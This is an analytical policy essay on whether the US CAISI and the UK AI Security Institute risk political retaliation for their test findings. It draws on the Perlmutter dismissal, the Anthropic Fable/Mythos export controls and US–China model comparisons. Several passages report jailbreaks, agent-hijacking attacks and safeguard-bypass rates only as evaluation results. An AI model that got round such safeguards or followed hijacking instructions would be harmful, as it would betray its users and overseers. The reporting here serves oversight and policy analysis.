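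The letter is only weak evidence that the government tolerates bad news. It criticised the safety methods of AI companies, most of them foreign, when Burnham wanted support for an international agreement. A cyberattack had just forced the work and pensions department to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An alarming assessment helped him make his case. He might welcome a letter about a failure in his own policy less.

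### Loss of access

Most of the companies whose models the UK institute tests are foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American parent company. A bad result therefore seldom leads to British job losses or embarrasses a company that ministers regard as a national champion. An American company with a complaint has less influence over British ministers than the back surgeons had over Congress, but it can respond more simply, by no longer giving the institute its models.

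Losing early access would damage the institute's work more than a modest budget cut would. Once a model is public, testers can use it as any other customer can, but they may not get a version without safeguards, such as the one used in the GPT-6 Astra tests. It is also too late for them to help the company fix faults before launch. Access is easy to withdraw because nobody has to vote or dismiss anyone, and a company can blame a tight schedule or security concerns.

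Two news reports in September 2026 raised concerns about the institute's access to new models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in the House of Commons about the report, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

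The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies." Seventeen days after the Politico report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times interpreted the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

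Neither episode looks like retaliation for a finding. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House was already deciding in July which companies could use new American models, so the request to hold models back from Britain extended an existing policy. The GPT-6 Astra result came out after the request. OpenAI or American officials may have seen it earlier, but that would not explain why the request covered Anthropic too. The chance that a finding caused the request is perhaps 5%. Anthropic's earlier decision is harder to judge because its reasons are unclear, but the institute's best-known result about the company, on Mythos, matched what Anthropic was already saying in public. A 5% chance seems fair there too.

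The two earlier forecast questions would miss this kind of penalty because they count only acts by someone with authority over the testing body. Britain needs a third question: within twelve months of a finding, will a company or the US government withhold a new model from the institute or delay access by at least 14 days? A strict version would again require a document linking the finding to the loss of access. The events of September would have satisfied the loose version for any finding from the previous year, so a yes on that version would be weak evidence of motive.

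Dependence on goodwill could also make the institute cautious. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Testers who need access to a company's next model have a reason to soften their report on the current one. The GPT-6 Astra report is good evidence against serious self-censorship, but outsiders can't see which results the institute kept to itself. In September a House of Commons committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting request, though the delay may reflect workload as much as caution.

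Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should do more than test models before release. It could help the government set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would make the institute less dependent on American companies, but it would also create British firms that could lose contracts because of the institute's standards and would find it easier to complain to ministers.

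### Findings that could turn ministers against the institute

A finding against AI used in public services would test the government's tolerance most. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in government services, and said they would seek similar deals with other companies. The technology department oversees both the institute and much of this work. If testers found that an assistant used by benefit claimants leaked personal data or could be tricked into giving false advice, the minister responsible for the institute might also have to defend the assistant. Alan Johnson was in a similar position when he dismissed David Nutt.

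Ministers could also resent a finding that threatened a large investment in Britain. A company planning a data centre or research office might hint that hostile testing made the country less attractive, which would give the government an economic reason to restrain the institute. Google DeepMind's London base gives it more political influence in Britain than its American rivals have.

The government's growth plans are a broader source of risk. Kyle presented the 2025 changes as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and ministers still justify spending on AI security partly by the economic gains it would protect. A finding that companies should delay using AI agents until monitoring improves would challenge that argument. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in July that Burnham would have to balance domestic priorities with a worsening geopolitical environment. He also needs American support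 for his G20 agreement, so a result that angered Washington in 2027 could hurt him politically more than the same result did in 2026.

British ministers would probably respond to such a finding quietly. They could move a subject to another part of the department, as they did with bias, or ask the institute to share its results only with officials. Dismissing the director would attract more attention, especially after the prime minister had publicly relied on the director's advice.

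## Assessing findings about domestic AI companies

Most of the companies that a critical American test could hurt are themselves American, and some of their leaders can get a cabinet secretary on the phone. Findings about them therefore look like an obvious trigger for retaliation. The argument has four steps:

1. The finding costs a company money or standing.
2. The company has access to senior officials.
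3. The company complains to them about the testing body.
4. The officials find it easier to punish the testing body than to make the company fix the problem.

The argument depends on all four steps happening. If each step had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen only 13% of the time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest on access and weakest on complaints.

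### How well each step holds up

A bad test result often costs a company little until somebody acts on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published faults that the UK institute found in their models and still sold the models. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks because of a fault that it said weaker models shared. Most of that loss came from the government's reaction, which nobody could have predicted from the technical result alone.

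Companies' access to senior officials is much easier to show. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the complaint that led to the withdrawal came from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but companies trusted him. Axios also reported that while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a G7 summit, the US centre's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington. Companies can therefore reach the people who control the testing body more easily than its own director can.

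No public record shows a company asking officials to punish the US centre for a test. OpenAI has asked for a stronger centre, and after the June dispute Anthropic offered government testers earlier access to its models, help from its staff and a share of its computing power. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the industry was calling for a more formal vetting process. Companies have selfish reasons to want one, since a federal test can protect them against a rival's accusations or against blame if something later goes wrong. But private complaints would not show up in public statements. OpenAI's support is also better evidence than Anthropic's, because Anthropic had just been under export controls and was hardly free to criticise its examiners.

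Officials could easily punish the US centre, because it has a small budget and an acting director. It would be even easier to ignore a result or keep it from the public, since neither requires dismissing anyone. If officials dislike the company tested, they may prefer to punish it instead. Retaliation against the centre is therefore most plausible when the result is already public and the company is on good terms with the government of the day.

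A leader who dislikes a finding can also act without hearing from any company, as may have happened with the head of the US Copyright Office.

### A favoured firm: the Copyright Office's report on AI training

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. On 9 May 2025 Shira Perlmutter, who led the office as Register of Copyrights, released a pre-publication report on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. That depends largely on fair use, a legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

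The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* that models used for research or analysis were unlikely to produce substitutes for the works they were trained on, which favoured fair use. But a company that used vast amounts of copyrighted work to make competing commercial content went "beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if it had obtained the works illegally. The office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention, and did not ask Congress for new rules.

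Even so, the report could have led to large costs for the industry. The venture capital firm a16z had told the office that meaningful payments to rights holders would cost AI developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that under the report's logic, older content industries could "thwart development of generative AI", according to CyberScoop. He also pointed out that judges, not the office, decide what counts as fair use.

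The White House personnel office emailed Perlmutter on 10 May to say that her job was "terminated effective immediately". She alleges that President Trump dismissed her because he disagreed with the report, and cites his later statements as evidence. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel wrote that she could probably establish this motive. Their opinion strongly supports her claim, but it was preliminary, and no court has yet held a trial on the facts.

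The main rival explanation is that Trump had already decided to remove her. The American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group, had called in April for the dismissal of both Perlmutter and her superior, the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden (Axios' *Trump administration fires top U.S. copyright official* (2025)). Trump dismissed Hayden on 8 May, the day before the report came out. Perlmutter may have hurried the report out because she expected to be next, in which case the timing would be weak evidence that the report caused her dismissal. But the group had named both women, and Trump did not dismiss them together, which counts against this explanation.

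Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, blamed Elon Musk. Morelle said it was "surely no coincidence" that Trump had acted less than a day after Perlmutter refused to approve Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. Musk owned the AI company xAI, was then advising Trump, and in April had replied "I agree" to a post calling for the abolition of intellectual property law. These facts show that Musk had a motive, but not that he spoke to Trump about Perlmutter or the report.

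There is perhaps a 60% chance that the report caused the dismissal, which narrowly passes the four-part test, and perhaps a 25% chance that a complaint from Musk or any AI company caused it. The case is therefore better evidence that leaders punish findings that threaten an industry they support than that companies ask them to do so. It also only partly resembles AI testing, because the report was a legal analysis and a company could not fix the problem by changing its model.

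### What the courts have decided about Perlmutter

Perlmutter sued on 22 May 2025. A district judge refused three times to protect her job while the case continued, reasoning that a temporary loss of office was not irreparable harm. On 10 September the appeals court disagreed by two votes to one and barred officials from interfering with her work during the appeal.

The majority reasoned that only the Librarian could remove the Register. Trump had named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as acting Librarian, but the judges thought the appointment was probably unlawful because the Senate had not confirmed him as Librarian. They compared the dismissal of Congress's copyright adviser to "the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Judge Walker, who dissented, thought that the Register exercised executive power and that recent Supreme Court orders therefore favoured the government.

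The Supreme Court delayed ruling on the administration's request to lift the order until it had decided two other cases about dismissals. It struck down job protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* but preserved it for governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. The next day, 30 June 2026, it refused the request about Perlmutter but said this was "not a ruling on the merits", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

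The dispute then went back to the lower courts. On 31 August Perlmutter filed a brief that relied on the Cook decision (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration replied that a Federal Reserve governor's protection from removal did not entitle Perlmutter to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The appeals court scheduled written arguments until 30 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Perlmutter v. Blanche*). Perlmutter was still in office in September, sixteen months after the email.

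The director of the US centre might not have the same protection. The appeals judges relied on the Copyright Office's place in the legislative branch and distinguished Perlmutter from executive officials whose removals the courts had allowed. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, which is in the executive branch. If Congress protected its director from removal, that protection might be open to legal challenge under the Slaughter decision, although the decision concerned more senior officers. Congress has been more willing to defend its own staff. On 8 June 2026 the House passed a bill that would have a bipartisan congressional commission choose the Librarian and end the Librarian's authority over the Copyright Office.

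### A disfavoured firm: Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

Anthropic was in open conflict with parts of the Trump administration when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos had fewer, and a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

Two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so a wish to hurt a competitor does not easily explain its complaint. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback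 on the model.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreign access to a technology. The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

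David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic did argue that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable wrote code to exploit a vulnerability, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

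Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that they were connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Security worries were probably part of the reason, because the White House had already threatened controls after learning that a foreign organisation with links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. But Anthropic's reputation made officials less patient. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one official told Axios, adding that some colleagues who had wanted to give the company a chance now had doubts.

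The US centre played a small part. Transformer reported that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Senior officials and business leaders who were competing for the president's attention made the important decisions. The case therefore supports the claim that companies can prompt quick action, but officials acted against another company rather than the tester.

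The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Anthropic later said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

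### Clearing a disfavoured firm or condemning it

A finding that a disfavoured firm's model is dangerous helps the firm's opponents. If the US centre had reported in June that Fable's safeguards were weak, the officials who imposed the controls could have cited the result in their defence and would have had little reason to punish the centre. The risk of retaliation would come from the firm's allies, or from a later government that saw the centre as a political weapon.

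Clearing the firm is more dangerous, because it suggests that the firm's opponents were wrong. Anthropic reported that the centre judged both the old and the new safeguards favourably. The verdict on the new safeguards gave the Commerce Department a reason to lift the controls, but the verdict on the old ones implied that the department had shut down a well-protected product. Lutnick, who controlled the centre, had signed the letter imposing the controls.

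Officials had already shown some hostility to another expert on Anthropic's side, a cybersecurity specialist the company had enlisted. According to Axios, they considered the specialist a "radical Democrat" and noticed that Chris Krebs, the election security official Trump had dismissed in 2020, had praised the specialist. A government tester who sided with Anthropic might have attracted the same suspicion, particularly one who had once worked for the company.

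But the centre's result became public with little political risk, because Anthropic announced it on the day the government lifted the controls, when Bessent and others wanted a settlement. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The centre would have run a much greater risk if it had published the same verdict on the old safeguards two weeks earlier, while Sacks was defending the controls.

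Fall resigned 20 days after Anthropic's statement, but no known source attributes the resignation to it. Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) mentions both events but draws no causal link. The case shows why a favourable result could be risky, but it does not provide an example of a reprisal.

A company's standing with the government can also change between a test and the publication of its result, so a tester who tried to choose politically safe results could easily guess wrong. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic before the June dispute, and it was negotiating with the company again within days.

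### A government supplier: when officials share the blame

If testers found a model unsafe after officials had approved it or begun using it, the finding would embarrass those officials as well as the company. People would ask why the officials had bought the model, what checks they had made, and whether they had ignored a warning.

The Fable dispute gives some idea of how officials might respond. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company said nobody had objected. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* asked why the government had acted days after the launch when it had been able to examine the model during months of closed testing. Officials blamed the company, and one said it had chosen wrongly at "every fork in the road."

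Blaming a disfavoured firm was easy. If the supplier had been a favoured firm, officials might have looked for someone else to blame, most obviously the testing body, which they could have accused of missing the fault earlier or of frightening the public. Dismissing a director for missing a fault would not be retaliation for finding it, but the two would be hard to tell apart if the same report revealed both the fault and the testing body's earlier failure to find it.

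More models are likely to fall into this category as government review expands. One official told Axios that any future model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Lutnick publicly took part of the credit for approving Fable. If the US centre later reported that a model approved in this way was unsafe, it would contradict the minister who can replace its director.

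The risk of retaliation depends on who used the model. If the Pentagon had bought it, the defence secretary would have to ask the Commerce Department or the White House to act against the centre. That would take time, and the commerce secretary might defend his staff. If the commerce secretary had approved the model, he could remove the director or restrict publication himself. The UK institute faces a similar problem, because the department that controls it also promotes AI in public services.

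Most findings about suppliers will probably still be resolved without a public dispute. Officials who depend on a model have a strong reason to learn about its faults before an attacker does, and they can privately ask the company to fix them. They may also have good security reasons to keep the findings secret. The risk of retaliation is greatest if the finding leaks, if the company can't fix the model quickly, or if testers advise the government to stop using it.

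### Naming the firm

Naming a firm gives it a stronger reason to complain, because customers and investors then know whose product failed. It also makes the finding easier for journalists to report and harder to ignore than a general statement that some leading models help hackers.

Criticising a single company can also divide the industry, because its competitors may welcome the result and defend the tester. The calls about Fable show that other companies will sometimes press the government to act against a named product. A finding that condemns every leading model gives the companies a common grievance. Perlmutter's report did not accuse any particular company in its conclusion, but it threatened the whole industry's way of obtaining training data, and it may have harmed her more than a finding about one firm would have.

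Leaving out the company's name offers only partial protection. It helps most when many companies could be responsible and the fault is easy to repair. Few companies make the leading models, so readers may identify an unnamed one from its model's release date or test scores. Officials who receive the full version will know the name anyway.

Testers can't measure the effect of naming a company from these cases alone, because the Copyright Office case and the June dispute differed in the kind of finding, the officials involved and the target of the punishment. It would be better to compare two similar faults that a testing body published, one with the company's name and one without. The UK institute named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and suffered no reprisal, which suggests that naming alone is not enough to cause one, at least when the company is foreign.

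### Timing and the choice between delay and repair

A company has more reason to complain about a finding it receives just after launch than about one it receives a month before release, when it can still fix the model privately. Anthropic, for example, had to stop selling Fable after three days. A finding at that stage can interrupt sales, break customers' software and make the company look careless.

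A planned share sale could give a company even more reason to oppose a damaging report. If investors learn of a serious fault shortly before the sale, they may pay less for the shares or refuse to buy. The company could repair the model later, but that would not recover the money lost in the sale. Its banks and existing shareholders would also have an interest in discrediting or postponing the report. No known finding from either testing body has caused such a dispute, so this judgement is based on incentives rather than experience.

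Asking for a delay is riskier for an institute than asking for a repair, because a delay costs the company revenue every day, helps its competitors, and makes the testers look like regulators. A repair takes engineering time and may make the product less useful, as Anthropic's new classifier did, but the company can keep selling or soon return to the market.

Officials can take credit for a repair, as Lutnick did when Fable returned. But if testers recommend a delay, officials must either overrule them in public or accept responsibility for holding back an American product. A testing body that describes a fault and leaves the remedy to others gives officials less reason to attack it, but its warning may be easier to ignore.

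Among findings of similar severity, the riskiest would be one that names a favoured firm just before a launch or share sale and calls for a delay. Leaving out the name would embarrass the company less, testing earlier would make acting on the finding less disruptive, and a workable repair would give officials a way to resolve the problem. The repair probably matters most, because it removes much of the company's reason to complain even after the finding becomes public.

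### The order of risk

The ranking below assumes that each finding is serious and becomes public. It applies mainly to the US centre. The order is probably the same for the UK institute, but the risk is lower because most of the companies whose models it tests are foreign. The top two places are close, and a finding about a favoured firm facing a long delay could rank above one about a supplier with an easy fix.

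| Risk | Finding | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A model that the government has approved or uses is unsafe | Officials share the blame, and some may control the testing body; the supplier may complain too |
| Second | A favoured firm's model is unsafe | The firm can reach senior officials, who may want to protect it; but it may prefer to repair the fault and keep government testing |
| Third | A disfavoured firm's model is safe | The result contradicts the firm's opponents; but it may help officials who want a settlement |
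| Lowest | A disfavoured firm's model is unsafe | The result supports what many officials already think, and they can punish the firm instead |

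## Assessing findings that weaken claims of national leadership in AI

American officials often say that American AI models are more capable than China's and safer to use. The US centre can test both claims, and some politicians have publicly committed themselves to a particular answer. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the centre's first comparison in September 2025, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

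Testers could contradict claims of American leadership in AI by finding that a Chinese model had drawn level or that the American lead was shrinking. They could also find that an American model's safeguards were easier to get past than a Chinese rival's. Or they could find that an official benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) had overstated the American lead, for example because American models had been trained on its questions. The government would then have to withdraw a number it had boasted about.

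### The early comparisons

In the report that Lutnick praised, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek did even worse on security. Agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. That model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. One American model delivered similar performance to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average.

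In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, however, Kimi scored 93.1 and beat all three American models in the comparison. GPT-5, the best of the three, scored 91.8. There were no known complaints about the evaluation.

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It based the estimate on nine benchmarks in five subjects, using a method from school examinations that treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then rescales ability so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving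 a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The eight-month lag depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. The centre's figure is more credible, because the centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public. But it gave the five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting could lengthen or shorten the lag. The centre also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The government can't have welcomed that result, but it appeared under a favourable headline.

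### The Kimi K3 test

The US centre and the UK institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The other test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave the overall exploit scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the best American models.

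Some of these figures are more certain than others. With no successes in 41 tries, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 9%. But Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of only ten tries, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two strongest models in earlier tests completed it six and seven times out of ten.

The text does not name the American models, although the centre's other comparisons do. The models were probably very new. In a report from two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the highest score on the same exploit benchmark, at 57%. The testers had also switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison covers what American companies had built and not what an ordinary customer could use. Leaving out the names also has a political advantage, because no company could complain that the government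 had ranked it below a competitor.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The test supports the claim that American models are more capable, but not the claim that they are safer, because their safeguards were switched off and could not be compared with Kimi K3's.

### Reports that came out during the publication stop

The centre published the Kimi K3 assessment six weeks after officials reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports. CAISI (2026) also released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on 17 July, and the centre released one of its successor, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. The instruction evidently still allowed reports on Chinese models, and later press accounts that the centre had stopped publishing its research were too broad.

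American models were ahead in the two July reports, but the one on GLM-5.2 was not very flattering to them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2 came out, and that the lag in cyber skills was only four months. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, a large improvement on DeepSeek's record ten months earlier. It was still less safe than the American models. It never refused to build an exploit in ten realistic tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than they did.

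GLM-5.3 was a bigger step. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the US centre also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run).

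The September report is now the most recent finding before the October plan to move the centre's officials to the White House. It barely changes the 5% chance that a finding provoked that plan, because White House involvement began months earlier.

These releases show that officials tolerated reports of a shrinking lead, but not how they would treat a report that the lead had gone. The July reports would have appeared whether officials published every comparison with a Chinese model or only those that American models won. Even the news about GLM-5.3 was already public when the centre confirmed it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had warned in August that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks.

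### Britain's measurement of the gap

In July, the UK institute published a less comforting result from testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The institute looked for the earlier closed model that each one matched. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

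The shorter figure comes from 70 small cyber tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. The institute trusted the network result less because it had fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the older American models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

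The institute was comparing open models with closed ones, but both open models were Chinese and the closed ones were American, so a politician would read the results as showing which country is ahead in AI.

A lag of a few months is also compatible with the large gap in the Kimi K3 test. The lag measures how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. When American models improve quickly, as they did in April 2026, four months can separate a model that fails at every full exploit from one that manages half of them. Other measures suggest a smaller gap, so anyone in Washington who wants to dispute a government finding has credible figures to cite. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of the gap on general benchmarks in June, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi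 K3 ranked in the top three on a private index, behind two Claude models.

The British government has little to fear from such findings, since it does not claim that British models lead the world. Ministers gave the institute more money three months later.

### Why a narrowing lead divides a government

The Trump administration had been arguing about Chinese models since at least 2025. Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, describes three proposals. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign firms. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office considered a public warning about Chinese AI labs. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that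 restrictions would stifle innovation defeated all three, but Kimi K3 later revived the argument.

Businesses have a stake in the outcome. Since February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, up from an average of 11% the year before. Some cost 18 cents to process the same amount of text that costs roughly $4 with comparable American models. David Sacks, by then an outside White House adviser, argued that a crackdown would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to handle, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

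Findings that the American lead is shrinking help people who want restrictions. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen cited the US centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 and said that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Some members of the president's own party thus used an unwelcome finding to support their case, and they would have had good reason to defend the centre that produced it.

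The same finding embarrasses officials who say that current policy is winning. If the lead shrinks while the government limits sales of advanced chips to China and keeps domestic regulation light, critics can say that one or both policies failed. Supporters can reply that the lead would have shrunk faster without those policies, and no model test can settle that dispute. The testers are most at risk of retaliation when the embarrassed officials control the centre and those who welcome the finding do not. In July 2026 the Commerce Department belonged to both groups, because it had considered restrictions and its secretary had declared American dominance.

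Officials embarrassed by a test result can also blame China, which lets them accept the result and announce a tougher policy without attacking the testers. The House chairmen accused Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, meaning that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did this illicitly. By contrast, President Trump had no foreign culprit to blame when he dismissed the labour statistics commissioner over weak job figures.

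### The missing propaganda results

The centre has stopped publishing one kind of comparison. By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). Under that month's AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish such tests where appropriate.

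The centre at first published results on how often Chinese models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. In December it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English. These two reports are not comparable because the centre added questions in between.

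No official is known to have explained why the reports left out propaganda, even after Representative Ro Khanna asked whether the tests would continue. The June halt in publication can't be the original cause, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report had left it out five weeks earlier. Lack of space is also an unconvincing explanation, since the 21-page GLM-5.2 report covered hijacking and safeguards in detail. Most likely, a small staff gave priority to hacking, which frightened officials more in 2026.

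A less innocent possibility is that the results had become inconvenient. A score of 7% in English gives American users little reason for alarm, and a private test found something similar. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Some Chinese models criticised their government freely, and one answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Officials who worry that Chinese models will spread Beijing's worldview to American users might not want to publish such results. But nobody has produced evidence that they held any back, and there is perhaps a 5% chance that an earlier finding is why the tests disappeared from the reports.

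### If Kimi K3 had won

Suppose the July result had been reversed, with Kimi K3 reaching step 28.5 on average and the best American models stalling at step 17. Kimi K3 would have produced 20 full exploits and the American models none.

Lutnick would have the most direct reason to object, because the centre belongs to his department and he has told the public that American AI dominates. He could ask for the tests to be repeated, which would be sensible after such a surprising result from a preliminary study. He could also keep the report secret on security grounds, using the June instruction as an excuse. If he wanted to punish someone, he could easily replace the centre's new acting director.

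The White House would probably split. Officials who wanted restrictions on Chinese models would circulate the result as proof, though some would prefer to circulate it in classified form. Sacks might attack the benchmark, or say that American safeguards had made American models too cautious, but as an outside adviser he could not punish the centre himself. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some prestige but gain an argument for action against cheap competitors. The House committees would want a hearing and be unlikely to support a budget cut.

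The US government could not keep the results secret on its own, because the UK institute would already have them. The institute could publish them without the Americans, though that would put its early access to American models at some risk. The US government would have to persuade the British government to keep quiet, and that request could leak.

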